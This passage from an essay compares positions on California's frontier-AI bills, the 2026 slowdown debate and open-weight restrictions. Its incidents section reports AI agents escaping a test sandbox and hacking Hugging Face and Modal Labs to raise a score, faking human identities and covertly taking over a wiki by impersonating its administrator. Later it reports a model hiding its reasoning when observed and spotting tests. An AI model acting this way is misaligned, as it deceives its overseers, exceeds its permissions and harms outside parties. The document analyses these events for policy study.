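|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can't foresee or prevent every misuse | Li, Ng | They must take reasonable care against critical harms | Facts about the bill |
| A "kill switch" would threaten programs that others have downloaded | Li | The shutdown duty covers only copies the developer controls | Words, and facts about the bill |
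| Universities could fall under the rules | Li | Only models that cost over $100 million to train, adjusted for inflation | Forecast |
| The bill ignores bias and deepfakes | Li | It has no rules on either | Priorities, and so partly values |
| The law should regulate uses of AI, not the technology | Ng | It regulates models | Means |
| Companies with closed models lobby for rules that hurt open rivals | Ng | It gives open-source developers one of nine seats on a new board | Trust |
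| The rules should be uniform across the country | Li | It gives way to federal law | Forecast about Congress |

The psychologist Gary Marcus replied to Li's op-ed in *Dear Fei-Fei*, where he pointed out that the bill didn't require developers to predict every use, and that the shutdown rule didn't apply to open models once they were out of the developer's control. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, likewise wrote that this exception was meant to make compliance possible for open-source developers. The legislature was still amending the bill in August, so anyone checking an objection needs the version the critic had at the time.

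Chalmers's method of elimination is well suited to the phrase "kill switch". Without it, most of Li's complaint disappears, since nobody proposed to let developers delete other people's copies of a model. But another clause would have affected open models. It would have required developers to consider what people could do with modified copies, and barred them from releasing a model if the risk was unreasonable. Bengio accepted this consequence and wrote that compliance for much more advanced open models would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". Li was right that the bill would affect open-source AI, but she objected to the wrong clause.

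Ng's main objection survives a close reading of the bill's text. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate the blender and the bomb. Bengio and the other signers of the letter compared AI to aircraft and medicines, whose makers must show that their products are safe. Each analogy assumes its conclusion, so it's more useful to ask who is in the best position to prevent a given harm. The law can punish someone who makes a pornographic deepfake, but punishing someone after a biological attack does little good, and the developer may be the only one who could have withheld the help. Ng would reply that developers can't guarantee this. The bill called for only reasonable care, so the two sides still disagree about how much reasonable safeguards achieve and what they cost.

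Ng has supported some regulation of how AI is used, including a US Senate bill on pornographic deepfakes and federal guidance on fake product reviews. Li wrote that she was not "anti-AI governance" and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill. Marcus objected that she had proposed nothing concrete against mass casualties or large cyberattacks.

The two sides mostly agreed on federal law. Li wanted uniform rules, and Bengio said he would also prefer federal rules but thought Congress was gridlocked. He has been right so far, and *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Jefferson Public Radio, September 2026) still described federal regulation as unlikely.

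Some critics shared the bill's aim. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told Fortune (2024) that making developers more accountable was "definitely in line with" the company's earlier positions, though he criticized the drafting. But LeCun considered fear of an AI takeover ridiculous, so he probably would have seen little benefit in even a well-drafted law against loss of control.

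Others rejected premises that Bengio and Li seemed to share. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, Rinehart (2024) argued that SB 1047 probably violated the First Amendment, among other laws, and that its supporters had barely thought about whether it would survive in court. He also thought that if advanced AI reduces mortality, people should be willing to accept even large existential risks. A judge could settle the legal question, but his view on risk is about values, and no amendment to SB 1047 would have satisfied him.

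### The expert report between the bills

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a group of researchers, co-led by Li, to propose safeguards for future legislation. The group published its report in June 2025. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the report recommended basing policy on evidence and balancing transparency, safety and trust against innovation.

SB 53 begins by crediting the group with "sound principles". It then endorses transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting systems, and makes each a legal duty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) concluded that the law adopts key elements of the group's report. Another firm, Steptoe, also saw the group's influence and noted that earlier, stricter proposals would have included a kill switch and third-party audits.

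Li, a leading critic of the first bill, helped write the report that gave both sides a starting point, but that doesn't mean she supports SB 53. Two of her published objections, to liability for misuse and to the kill switch, don't apply to the new law. But SB 53 still selects models by the computing power used to train them, which she had called arbitrary, and it doesn't address bias or deepfakes. Her 2024 op-ed alone isn't enough to predict how she would have voted on it.

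Newsom's stated reason for the veto is even harder to reconcile with his signing of SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he had objected that SB 1047 based strict standards on a model's size without enough regard for whether it was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 figure and also applies regardless of setting. Perhaps he objected to a size threshold only when it triggered heavy duties, or perhaps his stated reason wasn't the decisive one.

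Senate votes suggest that lighter duties mattered more to the governor than to the senators. The State Senate passed the final version of SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill. It passed SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). If senators had objected mainly to the audit and shutdown requirements, SB 53 should have passed by a much larger margin. The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Opposition grew over the summer even though amendments softened the bill, so something other than its text must have changed some of these votes, most likely the public campaign against the bill.

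### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois and New York now have laws similar to SB 53. California returned to audits on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state certify independent organizations that check AI systems, and AB 1405, which requires auditors to register and sets standards for their independence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires developers to have an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit is relevant under SB 813, but not conclusive.

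The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws because they would create separate Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both and called on Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. It had less to lose than in 2024, since SB 1047 would have required it to hire an auditor every year, while SB 813 makes hiring one optional and offers a possible legal advantage for doing so.

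In April 2025, Fathom (2025) published a letter in which an unusual group of 21 scholars and policy experts supported SB 813. The signers included Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that is often skeptical of regulation. They acknowledged they might disagree about other policies. The letter is an incompletely theorized agreement on an actual bill, and it is more specific than most of the joint statements.

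But the bill changed between their endorsement and Newsom's signature. In the April version, the attorney general would have accredited bodies that set safety standards, and companies that volunteered to follow them would have received some legal protections. In the final law, a different agency certifies auditors, and the legal benefit is much vaguer. The letter shows that Hinton and Bengio could accept a voluntary scheme with some protection from lawsuits, but not what they think of SB 813 as it stands.

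Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further changes by 16 November. They were to consider an emergency shutoff for frontier models, independent checks of companies' safety plans, outside verifiers working inside the companies, and a requirement to report more kinds of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order itself doesn't require a shutoff.

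Newsom named four experts to advise on the recommendations. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), they include Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and had signed the April 2025 letter, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

### Who moved, and what had changed

| Person or organization | Position on SB 1047 | Later position | Likely reason for the difference |
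|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom | Vetoed it | Signed SB 53; in 2026 asked for advice on shutdown and outside checks | Lighter text in 2025; in 2026, events and public alarm |
| Dean Ball | Opposed it | Praised SB 53 | Text |
| Anthropic | Opposed an early version | Thought the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Text |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Supported SB 813 and AB 1405; asked for mandatory national rules | Text, but tactics could also explain it |
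| Hinton and Bengio | Supported it | Supported an early, voluntary SB 813 | No change of direction; they accepted less |

Ball, the former White House adviser who debated Tegmark about superintelligence, is the clearest case. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he objected in 2024 to having unelected officials set vague guidelines and to holding developers liable for crimes that other people commit with their models. SB 53 has neither feature, so he was able to like it while keeping both objections.

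Newsom's later move is different, because by 2026 he was asking for advice on a clause much like one he had vetoed. Jefferson Public Radio links this "change of tune" to public alarm over the attacks by AI agents, and also describes him as a likely presidential contender in 2028. He may think the danger has grown, or he may think voters believe it has. Observers can't easily tell these motives apart, but the difference may not matter to a researcher who wants to know whether the rule has become more likely.

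### National law instead of state law

Much of the argument over these bills has been about whether Congress or the states should act. A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws. Companies that operate nationwide complain about having to follow fifty sets of rules, while supporters of state laws fear that Congress would pre-empt those laws without replacing them.

SB 53 shows that few people hold a consistent principle about which level of government should regulate AI. It gives way to federal law, and lets a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. But it also overrides any recent city or county rule in California on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The state justified this with the same argument for uniformity that companies make against state laws.

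A call for "a national standard", like a call for "a pause", is not very informative until someone says what it would contain. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht proposed that Congress override a broad range of state AI laws and, in return, adopt narrow safety measures for frontier models. He noted that Ball had made a similar case the week before. Someone who calls for a national standard might want both parts of this trade, or only the override, which would mean fewer rules.

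A deal in which Congress adopted a frontier safety rule in exchange for overriding state AI laws could suit some technological optimists and some safety advocates at the expense of people who weren't party to it. On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 947, a bill sponsored by California's labor federation that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If Congress wrote the override broadly, it might override laws like this one, and AI ethics researchers who care more about automated dismissals than about superintelligence would have good reason to oppose the deal.

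The companies' positions on national rules should also be compared with their actions. OpenAI asked for mandatory national requirements on 9 September 2026. Later that month its name was on a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit. The accord is voluntary, and Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the meeting where company executives endorsed this approach as favoring self-regulation over government oversight. OpenAI can consistently accept a voluntary accord while it waits for a law, but its support for or opposition to a particular bill in Congress would be better evidence of its views.

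### Do labels decide positions?

In October 2025 Ball argued that people had begun to choose positions in AI policy by reacting against a group they disliked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) calls the two groups "accelerationist" and "safetyist". Ball thinks choosing positions this way makes compromise impossible and leads each group to watch only the other. Safetyists worry about their opponents' super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Accelerationists worry about SB 53, which Ball considered "really-not-very-harmful" and in many ways good. Meanwhile, he says, the defenders of the status quo still shape most policy.

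Some evidence supports him. In a Lawfare podcast after the veto, the law professor Kevin Frazier said SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community, and people who didn't support it could expect to be less welcome. If so, some members may have backed the bill to keep their friends, and some critics may have opposed it because of who wrote it. Senate opposition grew as the bill became milder, which also fits his account, though lobbying by companies could explain that too.

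Super PACs might strengthen the effect. They support or attack candidates, who take positions on many issues, so a donor who objects to one clause on audits has to fund everything else a candidate stands for. But super PAC spending mostly reflects what wealthy donors and companies want, so it's weak evidence about what researchers think.

Ball's record counts against the strong version of his claim. He opposed one of Wiener's frontier bills and praised the next, for reasons anyone can check in the text. Hammond signed a letter with Hinton and Bengio. Musk supported SB 1047 despite having criticized Wiener, while Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat like Wiener, opposed it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball called himself a skeptic of regulation and a techno-optimist, but said he still worried that AI could go badly for humanity. Neither label captures why he opposes many rules, which is that he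 fears they could lock society into a worse path.

These are mostly prominent people who read bills for a living, and labels probably matter more to people who don't. An experiment could measure the effect by showing AI researchers the terms of SB 53 without its name, telling a random half that safety advocates wrote it and the rest that technological optimists did. A large difference in support between the two groups would show that the problem Ball describes is real among researchers. His other claim, about attention, already looks plausible. California's legislature passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on a single day in August 2026, and the fight over frontier models concerned only a few of them.

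### When support for a bill means less than it seems

People can support a whole bill for the sake of one part. SB 1047 also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford their own. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog by a supporter of the bill, this came from a progressive nonprofit whose wish list somebody had combined with the safety advocates' list. The screen actors' union and many Hollywood artists supported the bill. But Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that it had "essentially nothing to do with" their concerns. He thought they were frustrated with generative AI and wanted to regulate it any way they could.

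People who want safer AI can even disagree about whether the same provision is good. Kodama, commenting on an early version of SB 53 on the Effective Altruism Forum, conceded that CalCompute might speed up AI development a little, but thought it too unlikely to be built to matter in judging the bill. That version also had a clause to fine negligent auditors, which the final law doesn't have, so those early comments don't show support for the law as passed.

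For tactical reasons, people and groups may back measures that are weaker or stronger than what they want. A safety advocate who wants a ban may praise a disclosure law because it's the most that will pass. Bengio called SB 1047 a "first step" and later signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, so his support for the bill showed only the least he would accept. A trade group might ask for national rules because it expects Congress never to pass any. The best evidence comes from positions that carry a risk or burden for whoever takes them, such as an employee's letter against an employer's policy, or a company's support for a duty it doesn't already meet. According to SB 53, the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so supporting that part of the law would have required little change from some of them.

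Silence on a bill is harder to interpret than a stated position. A researcher who said nothing about SB 53 may have approved of it, thought it too weak to bother with, been too busy to comment, or worked for a company that discourages public comments. Most of the thousands of researchers who answered the large surveys have never taken a public position on any bill. The dozen or so people named in every account of SB 1047 enjoy public argument or feel obliged to take part in it, and they may hold stronger views than their colleagues.

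A bill can win support by requiring less. SB 53 left out the audits, the shutdown duty, the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and the large penalties, so people who accepted it may still disagree about all four. Newsom's 2026 order brought shutdown and outside checks back into consideration. If a new bill includes them, Ball and Li will again be able to say whether they objected to the measures themselves or to the way SB 1047 was written.

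## Policy disagreements that remain when the wording is settled

Precise wording in a bill shows where people disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement. By late 2026, there were enough public statements to compare positions on three questions: whether to slow the development of frontier models, whether governments should restrict open weights, and whose concerns should come first in AI policy. People's answers depend partly on their forecasts, their values, and whom they trust.

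### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involving AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, gave every side something new to argue about. On 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment. They had broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

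Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts two more major incidents. In one, agents created fake human identities during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the other, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. They impersonated its administrator with a username that replaced a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic letter. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before the public did.

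### Preparing to slow down, and slowing down

A week after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also warned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development.

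Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the open letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). He stresses that the signers wanted governments to prepare and took no position on slowing down now. Some reporters missed this. CNN reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported that the signers wanted the means to slow down in case it becomes necessary.

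OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Its signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI. Most employees at the leading labs didn't sign, though. An early count that Mowshowitz quotes put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include lawyers and salespeople, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

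Those who did sign disagree about when to use the tools. Ball doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks companies must coordinate a slowdown to survive. One of his colleagues, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

| Person or text | Build the means to slow down | Slow down now | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe |
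|---|---|---|---|
| The July letter | Yes | No position | No position |
| Ball | Yes | Undecided | Criticized the 2025 statement |
| Gao | Yes | Yes, through coordination | No position in his comment |
| Mowshowitz | Yes | Yes for companies that can't meet safety requirements | Signed the 2025 statement |
| Amodei, since September | Yes | Yes | Rejects stopping or pausing |

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, went through the letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed but thought it played down the danger. In his view, the signers should have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's wording but thought many fewer people would have signed if the letter had said "stop". He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous so that it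 could cover both today's hacking incidents and human extinction.

The best argument for preparing holds whether or not one expects disaster. The Institute for Law & AI assumes that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what abilities or risks it will bring, and that governments will end up overseeing it in some form. If so, it makes sense to build the capacity to govern AI before deciding what to restrict.

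Preparation is also controversial, because an agency with the power to measure and limit training may use that power sooner or more broadly than some of its early supporters wanted. Mowshowitz reports that some opponents see even the groundwork for an international agreement as a step toward tyranny. He doesn't take them seriously, but a more moderate version of the worry is reasonable, and a legislature could address it by requiring a separate vote before anyone uses the power.

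### Amodei's case for slowing down now

In September, Amodei went further than the letter and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. He thought this had begun to speed up progress drastically around the summer. The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He conceded that nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally indifferent to what people wanted, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

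He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and look at how it trains models as well as at the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
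3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the others comply.

The first step is fairly specific, but the second sets no limit. Amodei said pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they are safe, and does not mean halting training. Two people could both support that but disagree about whether enough time is two weeks or two years.

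He also said he hadn't wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have had little to study. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Someone could therefore have opposed a pause in 2023 and support a slowdown today without changing their mind about the value of caution.

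Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support for the plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed it. Musk replied only "Dario is right," while Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI.

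Governments were less receptive. Romero reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The two countries later set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which can help them respond to an accident but doesn't limit AI training.

Amodei became more specific in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

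Limiting the pace of AI progress requires a way to measure it. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". In November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and proposed this as a measure for pacing. Perplexity indicates how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is easy to measure, but if a company used later training to make its model much better at hacking, the perplexity from the first stage of training might hardly change. A law based on this number alone would therefore miss some of the progress people worry about most.

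### Whether progress could run away

Much of the disagreement about speed depends on how strong recursive self-improvement will become. In the simplest model, each gain in AI's abilities leads to a further gain k times as large. The gains then add up to

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), if k is less than 1

If k is 0.2, a gain of 1 eventually becomes 1.25 and stops there. If k is 1 or more, the further gains never shrink, and the total keeps growing until something else limits it.

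The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. That would put k between 0.1 and 0.2 in the simple model. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. Anthropic's benchmark scores improved in one year by as much as they would previously have improved in two, and METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that k is close to 1, because a company can double its speed once and then stay at the new speed. Repeated measurements would help show whether AI's contribution keeps growing as models improve, in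 which case Naam is probably wrong, or levels off, which would weaken the case for an emergency slowdown.

Amodei worries that AI will progress too fast for people to understand and control their systems, which could happen even without an intelligence explosion. Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, doubted that the debate over explosions matters much in practice, because AI is improving so fast anyway.

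Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", also doubts that an explosion is coming. In a September 2026 note, he pointed out that many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in AI research, because people will still do the work that falls between tasks and can't be specified in advance.

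Narayanan also thinks this human bottleneck keeps people in control, and that full recursive self-improvement could remove the bottleneck. He therefore called such self-improvement a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. In the same note he welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. Amodei's proposed law would also prevent such self-improvement. Narayanan, OpenAI and Amodei disagree about how close full self-improvement is, but they could all support a rule against it.

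People may still disagree about what "full" means. For example, they may disagree about whether the loop is closed when AI agents choose the experiments, run them and train the next model, while a researcher approves a summary once a month. They may also disagree about a case where five researchers can stop the process at any time but haven't understood it for weeks. Narayanan wants enough points of contact for oversight without a person in every task, which doesn't settle either case.

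He can support such a rule without supporting a general slowdown. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor rejected the idea that AI will reach a critical point at which people can no longer stay in control. People who share that view, or who find an AI takeover ridiculous, as Yann LeCun did in 2023, would expect slowing every frontier model to delay benefits and achieve little.

People with identical forecasts may still value a delay in AI development differently. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people will die because of a one-year delay. Better forecasts can help people estimate how many deaths a delay might cause and how much risk it might avert, but people would still have to decide how to weigh patients who die while waiting against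 a small chance that everyone dies.

### Halting the race or making it safer

Safety advocates have a similar dispute among themselves. In October 2025, Max Tegmark divided them into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*. According to Tegmark, people in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable because of competition, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first and as safely as possible. People in Camp B think nobody should race to build it, because it might be uncontrollable or lead to tyranny, disempowerment or extinction. He wrote that Camp A tends to favor voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favor binding standards like those for medicines.

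Some readers disliked the division into two camps. One worried that it would make people more tribal, and pointed out that Camp B combines people who would never build superintelligence with people who would wait until it is safe. Another replied that people in both groups want the same thing now, since both need the race to stop first. But a third thought the two groups might recommend different actions, because someone who eventually wants safe superintelligence wouldn't want to make it permanently impossible.

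One commenter suggested that the camps disagree because Camp A thinks stopping the race is nearly impossible, while Camp B thinks the same of building superintelligence safely during a race. Both may be right, in which case each camp is choosing the strategy it considers less hopeless. Another commenter used to think that responsible people should build superintelligence before someone evil does, but gave up this view after realizing how hard superintelligence is to align. They still worked on alignment as a last line of defense because they suspected that the attempt to stop the race would fail.

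A self-described Camp A reader complained that people who want a ban don't explain how to get one. The reader thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a ban, had ignored US politics and the difficulty of enforcing a worldwide treaty, and would have found a plan modeled on a real nuclear arms agreement more persuasive.

Safety advocates can reply that relying on the companies isn't realistic either. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. She notes that in 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

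Some of the evidence on whether companies can make AI safe during a race is also discouraging. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was in a test around half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass that test. If researchers found a reliable way to tell good behavior from acting, some people in Camp B would have less reason to stop the race. If such methods kept failing as models improved, Camp A's position would be harder to defend.

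Amodei shares some views with each camp. Like people in Camp A, he favors continued development and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also wants binding law, including limits on self-improvement, which Tegmark associates with Camp B. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which careful companies push their rivals to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, and that its idea of "the top" is woefully inadequate.

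Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound *everyone*. If Amodei said yes, his disagreement with people who want a pause would be mainly about whether governments can enforce a treaty, and better ways to verify compliance could narrow it. If he said no, they would disagree about benefits and safety even under a perfectly enforced treaty.

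### Restricting open weights or building resilience

Once a company has released a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone can remove the safeguards and use the model where the developer can't monitor it. People who favor restrictions think some abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, are too dangerous to release this way.

Supporters of open release point to its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing tools already allow:

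marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

To use invented numbers, suppose criminals with existing tools will cause $10 billion of damage next year. With the new model they would cause $11 billion, but defenders who use it would prevent $2 billion of that. The release would therefore reduce expected harm to $9 billion, a marginal risk of minus $1 billion. A regulator who looked only at the crimes committed with the new model would get the impression that the release increased harm.

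However, the comparison has a weakness when companies release one model after another, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a regulator allowed any release that added less than $1 billion of harm, ten releases that each added $500 million would all pass and together add $5 billion. Nor can anyone measure the marginal risk of an undiscovered ability. The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies government power to keep some products off the market.

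Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They call a government measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, and bypasses the normal democratic process. Such measures may sometimes be right, but they need a stronger justification.

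They also doubt that restrictions on access would last. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and the two authors thought publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for years, a government would have to restrict open weights and even paid online access to capable models. The two authors would rather invest in resilience, which means making society harder to attack and quicker to recover. For example, hospitals, schools and power grid operators could use AI to find their weaknesses, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders.

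Their best example is software that searches automatically for security holes. Such tools have long outperformed unaided people and are free to download, yet they became mainly a means of defense. The authors admit that the transition to the internet caused problems, since teenagers could shut down major websites for a while.

The few months that restrictions might gain could still matter. If a company withholds a hacking model for three months, a bank that fixes its systems in two will be safe when similar models spread, but a hospital that needs nine will still be exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, since they think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure too.

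Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect developers to build models that nobody can misuse. Summarizing one of their earlier essays in *At a glance*, they compare this to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. But people don't have to share their view of AI to accept their policies. One critic argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that they are deeply wrong about what AI is but may have the right policies. The critic thinks the West mustn't slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their attacks, precisely because AI isn't normal.

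The argument became more public on 24 July 2026, when 235 companies signed a letter organized by Microsoft in favor of American open-weight models. Nvidia and Amazon signed it, as did OpenAI eventually. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's claims that closed models can be breached, be misused or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them concentrates power.

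Anthropic didn't sign, and published its own position three days later. Amodei warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than the United States, and that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. The 235 companies had defended distillation as a legitimate technique. Anthropic also said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, so describing the dispute as for or against such a ban misstates its position.

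The incidents of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's closed models, so closed weights do not guarantee safety. But OpenAI could shut its agents down, which no developer can do with copies on other people's computers. Engadget's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* reports that Anthropic found several scientists using Claude for what it called "biological misuse". A company can look for such misuse when people use a model through its service, but not when they run a downloaded copy.

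It would help to ask a narrower question. May a government forbid a company to publish a model's weights if the model has failed an independent test of whether it helps people make a biological weapon? Anthropic could say yes without supporting a general ban on publishing weights. Narayanan and Kapoor have asked supporters of restrictions to say exactly where they would stop, and this rule would be one answer. The two might still oppose it, because a similar model could appear elsewhere within months and a government could later extend the power to other models.

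Experiments could narrow the factual part of this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think that materials, equipment and practical skill would still stop most people from making a biological weapon with AI's help, and they suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI to find the gaps. If volunteers with AI got much further than volunteers with only a search engine, that would strengthen the case for restricting the model. If both groups failed at the same laboratory step, controls on that step would look like a better policy than restricting the model. But people who agree on the results may still disagree about how much freedom to give up for a small reduction in risk.

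### Who sets the agenda, and who checks the companies

AI ethics researchers and other critics of the industry may want outside checks on companies and still reject the companies' own proposals. The critic Eryk Salvaggio raised this problem in November 2026 when discussing a METR report, commissioned by Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. It said that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence, supposedly because it might help other companies. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public that week and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

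METR's estimate may be right, but readers can't check it without the redacted evidence, and the company that redacted that evidence stood to gain if investors believed its technology was improving itself.

Safety advocates often answer such doubts by defending people's sincerity. Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed it was sincere. He thinks that people who see only hype or an attempt to capture regulators may be avoiding a disturbing possibility. He may well be right about the signatories he knows, but this doesn't answer Salvaggio, because auditors can be honest and still depend on a company for access and income.

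Mowshowitz shares some of Salvaggio's concerns. In his reply to Amodei, he complained that the companies weren't giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also thought a company could easily produce a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

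A legislature could write an audit rule that addresses these complaints. For example, a public agency could choose the evaluators, companies could pay into a common fund instead of hiring them directly, and the agency could read the unredacted report and decide which parts had to stay secret. Critics who still rejected the rule would be objecting to something other than the auditors' independence. To find out how much independence matters, the agency could have two teams examine the same model, only one of them paid by the company, and compare their findings.

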